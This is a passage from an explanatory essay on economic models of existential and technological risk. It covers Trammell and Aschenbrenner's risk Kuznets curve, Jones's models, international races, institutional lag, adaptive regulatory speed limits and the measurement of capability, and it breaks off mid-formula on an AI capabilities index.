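They make three assumptions about the elasticities. The first is that a is above zero, so new technology always adds danger unless society does more to contain it. The second is that b is above 1, so early sacrifices reduce the hazard more than later ones of the same size.

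The third assumption is that b is greater than a, and the optimistic results depend on it. Suppose capability grows 1% and society spends all the extra output on safety. Consumption stays the same, K also grows 1%, and the hazard changes by (a − b)%. If b is greater than a, society can become safer without consuming less. Otherwise, the hazard can fall towards zero only if consumption does too, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

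A single planner chooses K at every moment. The planner values consumption, counts only the years that humanity survives, and discounts later years at a fixed rate. Let v be the value of the future, meaning the total of all those discounted years. Giving up another 1% of consumption lowers the hazard by about b%, which makes losing v less likely. The planner gives up more until the next 1% costs as much as it gains:

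consumption^(1−γ) = b × h × v.

The left side is the cost of the sacrifice and the right side is its benefit.

### Why survival depends on the curvature of utility

The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Another 1% of consumption is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one if γ is 1, more to the rich society if γ is below 1, and less if γ is above 1. When γ is 1.5, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the value of another 1%.

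When γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how good consumption can make life. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set consumption to 1 and utility to 0 at the point where life is no better than death. With γ at 1.5, utility is 1 when consumption is 4, 1.5 at 16 and 1.75 at 64, and it never reaches 2. A rich society already has most of what consumption can provide, so it gains more by making its future secure than by consuming more.

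The planner's equation shows how the hazard behaves in the long run. The figures below assume 2% growth, a 2% discount rate, a = 1 and b = 2.

- If γ is above 1, the cost of giving up 1% of consumption falls towards zero as society gets richer, while v approaches a ceiling. The hazard therefore has to fall exponentially, by 0.4% a year if γ is 1.5. It adds up to a finite total, and survival is possible.
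- If γ is exactly 1, the cost stays constant while v grows in a straight line. The hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow, and catastrophe is eventually certain.
- If γ is below 1, the cost and v grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level. With γ at 0.5 that level is 0.5% a year, and society can expect to last about another 200 years.

Survival is therefore possible only if γ exceeds 1. This condition doesn't depend on the discount rate. Even a planner who cares very little about the distant future eventually makes the world safe enough that humanity has a chance of lasting forever, because the people alive at each date are rich enough to want safety for themselves.

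Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics, where values above 1 are common. The evidence comes from how people save, work and invest. Using this estimate here assumes that people would make the same trade-offs over a small chance of extinction.

The result also requires fast growth. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the power would have to be above 5 with these elasticities and γ at 1.5. With slower growth, society would not become rich soon enough to keep the total hazard finite.

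### What the simulation shows

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate their model with γ = 1.5. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is roughly the present. The table shows their path at four dates. Its figures are approximate solutions to their equations, with capability and consumption set to 1 today.

| Years from today | Capability | Constraint (K) | Share of potential consumption given up | Consumption | Hazard per year |
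|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1 | None | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 125 | 12 | 3.5 | 71% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 325 | 665 | 40 | 97.5% | 17 | 0.04% |

The planner does nothing to reduce the hazard for the first century. Today, the loss from giving up 1% of consumption would be about twice the gain. Over the next 25 years, the loss shrinks as people get richer, and the gain grows because the hazard is higher and the future is worth more. Around year 100 the loss and gain become equal, the planner begins to give up consumption, and the hazard starts to fall.

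Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve. They have long used the idea to describe pollution, which may increase as a country industrialises and decrease once its people can afford to clean up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call theirs the "existential risk Kuznets curve".

In this simulation, the chance of surviving for ever from today is about 65%. Most of the danger comes after the peak, since only about a twelfth of the remaining cumulative hazard falls in the next 25 years. The hazard then takes about a century to return to today's level. The dangerous period lasts for centuries even though policy is ideal.

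In the long run, capability grows 2% a year and constraint only 1.2%. The hazard still falls, because

a × g − b × k = 1 × 2% − 2 × 1.2% = −0.4%.

In this model, the ratio of capability to constraint is consumption, which grows 0.8% a year without limit. Wealth leads society to add enough constraint to reduce the danger, but the gap, measured as a ratio, keeps widening.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then imagine technology jumping ahead ten years today. The hazard rises immediately, but society skips the risk it would have faced over the next decade, so its chance of survival still rises, though by only about 0.7 percentage points. Under the same equations, a planner who discounted the future at 1% instead of 2% would start making sacrifices about 22 years earlier, and the chance of survival would be about 78%. They find that richer societies and more patient ones can end up behaving alike,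 but patience helps much more than wealth early in the curve.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the hazard function's parameters so that the danger would be near 0.1% a year today and would peak near year 100. The 0.1% figure comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Because the parameters were chosen this way, the simulation's percentages aren't forecasts, and they can't show whether the real peak is close.

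A century of complete inaction is also unrealistic, since governments already spend something on safety. The planner waits because the first sacrifice has a limited effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the first precautions are extremely effective, the planner starts early and the hazard still rises before it falls. In another variant, each extra unit of safety equipment adds an independent safeguard. Smaller sacrifices are then enough, and the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%.

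Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model assumes ideal policy, but the evidence they cite on the effectiveness of precautions is hard to reconcile with that assumption. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would cut that decade's existential risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. This implies that b is at least 87 for the first sacrifices, compared with 2 in the simulation. At the simulation's present level of danger, those sacrifices would be worth roughly twenty times their cost. Either the estimate is far too optimistic, or actual policy is far from ideal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that Shulman and Thornley believe the latter.

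### Faster growth under ideal policy

In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that speeding up technology typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or the speed itself is dangerous. Without policy, total transition risk rises with speed if z, the exponent on speed in the hazard function, is above 1. With policy, faster progress also leads the planner to take more precautions. Once the planner is making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers risk if z is below 1 + b/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values.

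That wide margin depends on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases costs the same whether ten laboratories are doing dangerous experiments or one, whereas protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their function exaggerates the savings from shared measures, and they expect that in other plausible models faster progress would raise transition risk.

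The December 2025 version centres on the safest growth rate, described earlier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that below this rate, faster technological development increases consumption and reduces risk, so there is no trade-off between consumption and safety. This implies that growth above the safest rate does involve a trade-off. They say development can make the world safer by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society willing to pay for more safety.

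Slowing down makes catastrophe less likely if the world is already growing faster than the safest rate. The business newsletter 2PM therefore goes too far when it takes the paper to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely.

### Jones on trading growth against danger

Charles Jones made similar assumptions about utility but reached a more cautious view of growth. His 2016 "Russian roulette" model contains only transition risk, so stopping growth eliminates the risk. When γ is above 1, the planner stops growth at some finite level of wealth, because more wealth is no longer worth the danger.

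Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a formula for the level of potential consumption at which a planner would stop technological progress. If each doubling of technology carries a 0.7% chance of catastrophe and γ is 1.5, the planner stops progress when potential consumption is about 2,600 times the level at which life is barely worth living. If γ is 2, the planner stops at 101 times that level. The same preference makes growth safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model but is a reason to end growth in Jones's. The two models differ on whether existing technology stays dangerous after progress stops.

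Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. According to Faster, Please's *AI acceleration*, he finds that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction, and that people should accept more risk if AI would help them live longer. Both results make sense if utility has a ceiling. Suppose a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, the present-day value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and people can either keep their present consumption or gamble on unlimited consumption. They should accept at most a one-in-three chance of extinction if γ is 1.5, and one in five if it is 2. If γ is 1 or below, they should accept any risk short of certainty. Living longer adds years to enjoy, so its value can keep growing after extra consumption has stopped mattering.

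Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of output a year. How much to spend depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk, but Jones finds that at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases he models, even without counting future generations.

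Actual spending seems to be far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or about $1.40 for every million dollars of consumption. They think this greatly understates what the world gives up to reduce the risk, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters. But even a thousand times as much would be only about 0.14% of consumption.

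Wealth also has this effect only when a catastrophe would end everything. A society with these preferences would give up the same share of its income to prevent a disaster that cut everyone's consumption by 10%, however rich it became. The case for growing caution is therefore weaker for the recoverable disasters that societies have the most experience of preventing.

### The first version and its hazard function

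Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of the paper alone in 2019 and revised it in 2020. In that version's model, workers and scientists produce either consumption goods or safety goods. The hazard rises with total consumption and falls with total safety goods, each with its own elasticity.

If a fixed share of people work on safety, consumption and safety goods grow at the same rate. The hazard then rises without limit if consumption has the larger elasticity, and falls if safety does. But if society can move people into safety work as it gets richer, and the difference between the elasticities is moderate, the hazard follows a Kuznets curve, rising at first and then falling. If the difference is too large and research gets harder too quickly, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

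An essay by Aschenbrenner, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), argues that faster growth shortens the dangerous period because people become rich enough to value safety sooner. The models of Jones and Aschenbrenner predict that societies increasingly put safety before growth, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds this prediction consistent with the data. However, people may be much more willing to buy safety for themselves than for everyone.

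Critics of the 2020 version objected most strongly to its hazard function. They doubted that the two elasticities would stay the same for centuries. Safety measures might be weak today and powerful later, in which case today's values would wrongly suggest that humanity was doomed. Society could also switch to safer products without consuming less. And because danger in the model depends on total consumption, population growth alone increases the danger. Aschenbrenner used totals because the climate responds to total emissions and a nuclear winter would depend on the total number of weapons.

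The later version answers much of this. It no longer relies on population growth, and an appendix extends the main results to a broad family of hazard functions whose elasticities can change. For each function, a 1% increase in constraint must lower the hazard by at least as much as a 1% increase in capability raises it. Even when this condition holds, an ideal planner can't give humanity any chance of surviving for ever if a and b are both 1.

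### The time of perils

Carl Sagan and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a uniquely dangerous period that began when people became able to destroy themselves and will end if they learn to live safely with that power. One economic explanation, based on the Kuznets curve, is that people today have enough technology to cause a catastrophe but are not yet rich enough to want to pay to prevent one.

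The value of surviving this century depends on whether the danger will pass. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 20% and can be reduced to 19%. In Thorstad's model, if every later century carries the same 20% risk, removing all of this century's risk is worth one century, so removing a twentieth of it is worth five years. If the risk instead falls to 0.01% per century after this one, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 centuries, and the same one-point reduction adds about 100 centuries.

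Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect such a fall. According to *Summary*, an outline of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but rejects the 2020 model's link between danger and consumption. The most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology, and if so, a society's willingness to consume less is not a strong reason to expect them to fall. An engineered virus, for example, can be just as dangerous in a society that consumes very little.

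Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their later model is robust to this criticism. They are right that danger in this model rises with technology itself rather than with consumption. But the model still requires that giving up consumption reduce the danger by a larger percentage than technology increases it. This is plausible if the money pays for vaccines or secure laboratories, but much less plausible if anyone can download instructions for a weapon that nobody knows how to stop. Thorstad's objection then becomes a doubt about whether b is greater than a, which no model can settle.

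A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that if the danger is low now but would peak very high, stopping growth might be better than going through the peak. Suppose a society could stop at a hazard of 0.001% a year, or continue and have an even chance of reaching permanent safety. Stopping gives it a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years but almost no chance of lasting a million. The better choice depends on how much the distant future matters. The commenter also suggests spending more on safety without slowing growth, which would lower the peak.

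### One planner or many

The model has a single planner who weighs the interests of everyone in the world. Real countries choose separately, and each pays the full cost of its precautions while sharing the benefit with the others.

The simulation's equations can show how much this matters. Suppose the world consists of several equal countries that each care only about their own people, and the hazard depends on their average sacrifice. When one of ten countries gives up 1% of its consumption, the world gives up only 0.1%, so that country gains only a tenth of the safety it would gain if every country did the same. It therefore starts making sacrifices much later. The table below uses the simulation's values for all other parameters.

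| Number of countries | Years from today until sacrifices begin | Peak hazard per year | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.18% | 65% |
| 2 | 48 | 0.28% | 49% |
| 10 | 105 | 0.9% | 11% |

The hazard still falls eventually, and survival remains possible whenever γ is above 1. But ten countries that each ignore the benefits to the others are far less likely to survive than a single planner with the same technology, wealth and values.

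Rivalry can be worse than free-riding, because countries and firms may gain from taking risks before others do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread among more firms, the firms put more into speed, and disaster becomes more likely.

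Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find no general rule that richer competitors buy more safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they would expect success to leave them worse off.

States face the same temptation. Under the standard theory of investment, an investor who is very unsure of the outcome should usually wait. But in *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan attributes this to a race to move first. A government may value safety highly and still hurry if it fears that a rival will build the technology first.

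A regulator can correct some of these incentives within one country. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that doesn't bear all the harm it might cause, or would take an outsized share of the gains. Nobody knows whether the firm's technology is safe, and people find out partly by using it more widely, which they can't undo, and partly by waiting.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case outcome by limiting how far the firm may scale up in each period and changing the limit as evidence arrives. The regulator doesn't need to know what the firm has privately learned. The result still holds if people can also make a dangerous technology safe over time, for example by passing laws or developing vaccines. The limit supplies the missing motive for safety inside one country, but it doesn't stop a firm in another country with a looser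 limit.

A rival can also limit how much safety a willing country can buy. In the AI scenario described earlier, Gan considers a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than a year, because a rival could catch up in that time. Even if the developer used all its computing power for safety research, meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises, however much consumption the country gives up.

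## When institutions respond late or lose strength

Real institutions work from old information and change gradually, and some get weaker, whereas an ideal planner sees the danger as it is and acts at once.

### A response that always comes late

A simple model shows what lateness does on its own. Suppose institutions know their own present strength but see capability only as it was τ (tau) years ago. They add constraint at a yearly rate equal to a fraction r of the gap they see:

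dK/dt = r × (C(t − τ) − K(t)).

If capability grows as e^(gt), constraint ends up growing at the same rate and stays at some fixed fraction A of capability. Substituting K = A × e^(gt) gives

g × A = r × (e^(−gτ) − A),

so the ratio of capability to constraint settles at

C/K = 1/A = (1 + g/r) × e^(gτ).

The factor 1 + g/r comes from slow action, and e^(gτ) comes from old information. The table uses r = 0.5.

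| Growth of capability | Ratio, information one year old | Lag in years, information one year old | Ratio, information five years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Doubles every year | 4.8 | 2.3 | 76 |
| Doubles every six months | 15 | 2.0 | 3,900 |
| Doubles every three months | 105 | 1.7 | 6.9 million |

At any steady rate of growth, delay makes the ratio of capability to constraint larger but does not make it keep growing. Suppose the hazard is proportional to this ratio and would be 0.1% a year if constraint equalled capability. With year-old information, the average wait for catastrophe falls from 1,000 years to about 760 if capability grows 10% a year, and to about 210 if it doubles every year. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, as it would be without the delay.

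The ratio does diverge if growth keeps accelerating, which corresponds to moving down the table. The lag in years shrinks at the same time, so someone who measured only the lag would think institutions were catching up. In the earlier example where capability becomes infinite after 20 years, institutions with year-old information would see a capability of 20 units on that day.

The ratio also grows without limit if institutions keep losing strength and r falls towards zero, even if capability grows no faster than before. With capability growing 10% a year and information a year old, the ratio settles at 1.3 if r is 0.5, at 3.2 if r is 0.05, and at 22 if r is 0.005.

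The assumption that institutions respond in proportion to the gap favours them. If capability doubles every year, they must add twice as much constraint each year as they did the year before. A legislature that can pass only so many laws a year can't do that. If institutions can add only a fixed maximum each year, total constraint grows linearly at best, and the ratio of capability to constraint grows without limit, as in Malthus, even if institutions respond without delay.

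### Why delay leads to overshoot

Even a stable ratio can be dangerous if there is an absolute level that society must not pass. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Whenever the team let population and industry grow until something stopped them, both rose past what the planet could support and then collapsed.

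The team blamed delays between causes and effects. Babies take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after family size falls below replacement level. Some carcinogens take 20 years to cause detectable illness. The team compared this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, where the extra delay between seeing and steering is harmless at a crawl but disastrous at normal speed.

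Suppose a pollutant is dangerous above 100 units and people notice the harm 20 years after the amount passes that level. By then the amount has reached 122 units if it grows 1% a year, or 265 if it grows 5% a year. Even if they stop all pollution that day, they have already overshot the limit.

Technical fixes did not prevent collapse in the simulations. In one run, the team cut pollution per unit of output by three-quarters and doubled farm yields. Industry then grew fourfold, and pollution still rose.

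These results are little evidence of whether institutions would respond in time, because the team assumed that they wouldn't. In the runs that ended in collapse, attitudes to family size, consumption and other social behaviour followed their historical patterns. The team stressed that none of these runs was a prediction, and that the model was no longer valid once collapse began.

Separately from its simulations, the Club of Rome report argued that institutions change slowly and almost always in response to an existing need. If so, τ includes the time harm takes to become visible. The report's example was the Green Revolution, the introduction of high-yield crops. In the Indian Punjab, where farmers owned fairly equal amounts of land, it created jobs. In Mexico, where a few large farms produced most of the gains, the average landless labourer worked 194 days a year in 1950 and 100 in 1960,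 and real income fell from $68 to $56. The report concluded that societies should prepare for such effects before introducing a technology on a large scale. The comparison supports preparation, but the two places differed in who owned the land rather than in how quickly their institutions changed.

Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, turns this into a general rule that innovation should go no faster than people can adapt and institutions can prepare. He argues that steady economic growth brings more innovations every year, and that each may create problems that need a response. Because people can absorb only so much change, unsolved threats pile up. He concludes that societies should stop pursuing endless growth.

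Pueyo in effect claims that institutions can add constraint only up to some maximum rate. He gives plausible reasons, but his equations describe energy efficiency and don't estimate that rate. New technologies also don't always need new rules, since one law that makes firms pay for the harm they cause can cover thousands of inventions. Even if he is right about the maximum, a society could respond by slowing only its most dangerous technologies.

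### When the ability to govern runs down

In *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era*, the economist Nguyen (2026) models a society whose capacity to govern is a stock that wears out. The threat is that AI-generated material swamps the knowledge researchers rely on.

Nguyen separates frontier knowledge, F, which is new and verified, from derivative knowledge, R, which recombines existing material and includes AI-generated text. Data quality is the frontier share of the total:

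Q = F / (F + R).

In the baseline, the productivity of frontier research is proportional to Q². Q starts at 0.85, so researchers are 72% as productive as they would be with perfect data. If half of all knowledge were derivative, they would be 25% as productive.

Society can screen out derivative material only if somebody can recognise it. Nguyen calls this ability epistemic capital, and its public part consists of peer review, shared benchmarks and public detection tools. It declines by 3% a year, and by up to five percentage points more as derivative material spreads. Replacing it takes skilled labour, and reviewers who learned from poor material are worse at the job. Because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay for it, nobody maintains it without public policy.

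There are two traps:

- In the governance trap, epistemic capital is so low that even screening everything could not stop data quality from falling.
- In the derivative trap, data quality is so low that frontier knowledge shrinks, which lowers quality further. Research subsidies cannot reverse this.

The baseline simulation starts in late 2024 and assumes no public policy. Society enters the governance trap after 15.1 years and the derivative trap after 24.0. For the almost nine years between them, frontier knowledge is still growing, but screening can no longer prevent its decline. Official figures don't reveal the problem, because weak reviewers mistake derivative work for new work. When society enters the derivative trap, measured frontier knowledge is growing 2.7% a year while the true amount is shrinking by about 1%.

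The order of the traps determines the order of the remedies. Screening alone is worth as much as a permanent 1.8% rise in consumption. Adding investment in the ability to evaluate raises this to 3.9%, and using every policy at full strength, to 6.8%. Each year of delay costs about 0.3% of consumption before the governance trap and about 0.5% afterwards.

The governance trap comes first in every variation that Nguyen reports. Where both traps occur, they are about 1 to 12 years apart. The gap is shortest when the spread of derivative material does not make epistemic capital wear out faster. The governance trap becomes escapable if reviewers' judgement depends only weakly on the quality of their data.

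Some evidence suggests that evaluation is under strain. Nguyen cites estimates that AI had modified 22.5% of computer-science abstracts by September 2024, and that editors of a group of microbiology journals contacted 6.8 potential reviewers per manuscript in 2022, up from 4.8 in 2016. But the rise in reviewer requests began years before ChatGPT, and an abstract that a researcher polished with AI may still report a new discovery.

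The timings are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. They apply only if nobody pays for public evaluation for decades, but universities and governments already pay for some. In the model, detecting derivative material takes about 14.7 years on average, whereas journals took a median of about 18 months to retract a set of randomly generated papers. Nguyen attributes the difference to journals catching the most blatant cases first. This is reasonable, but it means the retractions are weak evidence of how fast screening really is.

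The model also assumes that AI mostly recombines what people already know. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that works produced almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major theoretical computer science conferences, are becoming more frequent. Nguyen acknowledges that the trap may never come if AI adds to frontier knowledge about as quickly as to derivative knowledge. The harm in this model is slower growth, so it describes one way constraint could fail but gives no estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

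### When technology speeds up more than people do

Institutions can also fall behind without getting weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. The speedup would be uneven, because people would not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

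If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

The delayed-response model gives the same result. Suppose capability grows 10% a year, r is 0.5 and information is a year old. The ratio is then 1.3. If ten years of growth happen every year, the ratio rises to 7.5. If institutions also receive information and act ten times faster, it stays at 1.3, because the formula depends only on g/r and g × τ. Speeding up only the information or only the action lowers the ratio from 7.5 to about 3. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration is weaker when safeguards don't speed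 up too.

AI could speed up institutions as well as technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse list many ways it might, including forecasting the effects of policies, checking facts, and helping to verify treaties. AI negotiators could also exchange secrets to reach a deal and then forget everything except its terms. Some evidence suggests that AI can improve people's reasoning too. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months.

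MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will be enough. AI that can manipulate public debate may arrive before AI that can help govern it, and people may come to distrust even good advice from AI. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials take years to train. AI therefore seems likely to do more to shorten τ, by providing information, than to raise r, because action depends on people agreeing. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to begin the slow work now, before they need its results, but do not argue that rapid progress is worse overall.

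Printing is an earlier technology that both helped and disrupted institutions. *Building Political Superintelligence* argues that cheap intelligence should transform society even more than cheap information did. But it notes that printing brought propaganda, riots and religious war, and that societies took roughly two centuries to deal with them.

### A conference that responded within a year

Some institutions respond much faster. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for both 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, its public list for 2027 had 1,665.

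By then STOC already had new rules. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, submissions and authors' names are public, and one author of each paper must explain it in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

Other conferences have reacted similarly. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers for 2027, or one if they had never published at a major conference in the field. Organisers have also tried using AI. Woodruff, in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, announced a trial for the 2026 conference in which authors could opt to receive an automated review of their papers.

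STOC could act quickly because it meets every year, its committee controls its own rules, and the problem was easy to see in the number of papers. A government negotiating a weapons treaty has none of these advantages. A fast response may still not work. Submissions doubled despite the new rules, and it is too early to know whether the rules help reviewers choose better papers.

### Limits that change with the evidence

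Another option is to make technology wait for institutions, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's proposed speed limit would. It lets people learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. Sometimes they need both, because if a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for years, neither a large short trial nor a small long one will reveal it.

To set the limit, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology in each period if it were in control and had only public evidence. The firm may expand the technology no further than that. The limit is adaptive because the regulator recalculates it as evidence arrives.

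An invented example shows why this works even if the firm knows more than the regulator. Suppose a technology brings society a gain of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 3 if it isn't. Society benefits on average if the technology has more than a 75% chance of being safe. The firm receives the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss, so it wants to go ahead whenever that chance is above 43%. Public evidence puts the chance at 80%, so the regulator permits expansion.

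If the firm's private tests lower its estimate to 40%, it stops voluntarily, and society is better off. If they lower it to 60%, the firm goes ahead although society would prefer it to stop. The regulator cannot prevent this without seeing the tests. But the firm never stops when society would want it to continue, so on average its private knowledge can only help.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem, which establishes the limit's worst-case guarantee, extends this reasoning to many periods and levels of use. It holds no matter how much more the firm stands to gain than society, or how much less it stands to lose.

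In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule that offers the best guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to change. Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the start, for example by adding taxes or subsidies below the limit. But a tax that falls as the firm expands encourages the firm to continue when it would otherwise stop, so the regulator would later want to change it.

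Where safeguards take time to build, the assumption is that a technology's harms are at least as hard to fix after people use it widely as before. Waiting while use is still limited then allows time for repairs as well as learning.

None of this determines how strict a limit should be in practice. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature, because further expansion taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. But a good outcome doesn't prove the risk was small. They leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

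In the model, the regulator also acts on new public evidence immediately, which real regulators rarely do. The effect of a delay depends on what happens to the limit in the meantime. If the limit stays fixed until the regulator has reviewed the evidence, society loses some of the technology's benefits, but capability cannot outpace the regulator. If the limit rises automatically unless the regulator intervenes, a delay allows the same overshoot as before.

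## Measuring capability

All the models so far represent capability as a number that grows by some percentage a year, but there is no agreed number for what a society's technology enables people to do. The claim that "capability grows faster than constraint" could be true, false or meaningless, depending on what kind of number could be found.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

| Scale | Everyday example | Relabelling that loses nothing | What one can say |
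|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any that keeps the order | The winner was faster than the runner-up |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant, or both | The rise from 10° to 20° is as large as the rise from 20° to 30° |
| Ratio | Weight in kilograms | Multiplying by a positive constant | A 20 kg sack is twice as heavy as a 10 kg sack |

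Finishing places in a race show who came first, but not whether they won by a second or a minute. Degrees Celsius are equal steps, but zero is only the freezing point of water, so 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. Kilograms have equal steps and a true zero.

Exam marks can show that one pupil is probably better at mathematics than another, but little more, because they are not a ratio scale of ability. A pupil with 60 marks has one and a half times as many as a pupil with 40, but on a harder paper the same two pupils might have scored 30 and 5.

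Proportional growth rates such as g and k need a ratio scale. A temperature rise from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is a 10% increase in the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 51.8, is 3.6%, so neither percentage describes anything about the weather.

The difference C minus K needs a common unit with equal steps. The ratio C/K needs a true zero for each quantity, but the units can differ, as in laboratories per inspector. The lag needs neither equal steps nor a true zero. If we know when constraint reached the level that a given capability required, relabelling the levels of both in the same way doesn't change the dates.

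### Why the comparison of growth rates depends on the unit

The example of the missile, whose area of reach grows twice as fast as its range, follows from a general rule. Suppose somebody measures capability by M = C^p instead of C, where p is any positive number. Taking logarithms gives

ln M = p × ln C,

so M grows at the rate p × g. To find the new elasticity, substitute C = M^(1/p) into the hazard function:

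h = c × C^a / K^b = c × M^(a/p) / K^b.

The elasticity falls from a to a/p. The product of the two is

(a/p) × (p × g) = a × g,

exactly as before. The hazard still grows at the rate a × g − b × k, as it must, since nothing has happened except a change of unit.

For example, the radius a bomb destroys grows roughly as the cube root of its energy, and the area grows as the square of the radius. Suppose constraint grows 3% a year with an elasticity b of 1, and bombs improve as follows.

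| Measure of the bomb | Growth (g) | Elasticity (a) | a × g | Faster than constraint? | Growth of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius destroyed | 2% | 3 | 6% | No | 3% |
| Area destroyed | 4% | 1.5 | 6% | Yes | 3% |
| Energy released | 6% | 1 | 6% | Yes | 3% |

Metres, square metres and joules all give proper ratio scales, and none is the true unit of destructive capability. For the same bombs and the same danger, someone who measures radius will report that constraint is outgrowing capability, while someone who measures energy will report the opposite. Whenever both growth rates are positive, capability comes out ahead if p is chosen above k/g and behind if p is chosen below it.

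If capability has only an ordinal scale, the shape of its curve is arbitrary. In the earlier example, capability is 2^t and constraint is 1 + t, so the gap grows without limit. Relabelling each capability level C as 1 + log₂C keeps the levels in order but turns 2^t into 1 + t. Capability now always equals constraint, although nothing in the world has changed. There is therefore no fact about which grows faster unless the two share a common unit. If they do, constraint must be relabelled in the same way, and it still lags capability by 6.5 years in year 10.

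By the chain rule, the product a × g stays the same under any smooth relabelling of capability that keeps the order. Here a is the elasticity, the percentage change in hazard per 1% increase in capability, and g is the percentage growth of capability. The elasticity may vary from level to level after the relabelling. Measuring capability more accurately is therefore not enough to determine whether danger is growing, because that also depends on how the hazard responds to capability.

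### Two measures of progress in AI

AI is a good test of how much this matters because researchers have put unusual effort into measuring it. Most of them start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that people often design benchmarks without formal ideas of validity or calibration, so an average score reveals little about why a model succeeds or how far its ability extends. Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models reach the top scores, which Epoch AI finds tends to happen within one to three years.

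The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by joining benchmarks together, 41 of them in Epoch AI's overview. It uses item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of models that link an unobservable trait to people's observed answers. The index's formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),
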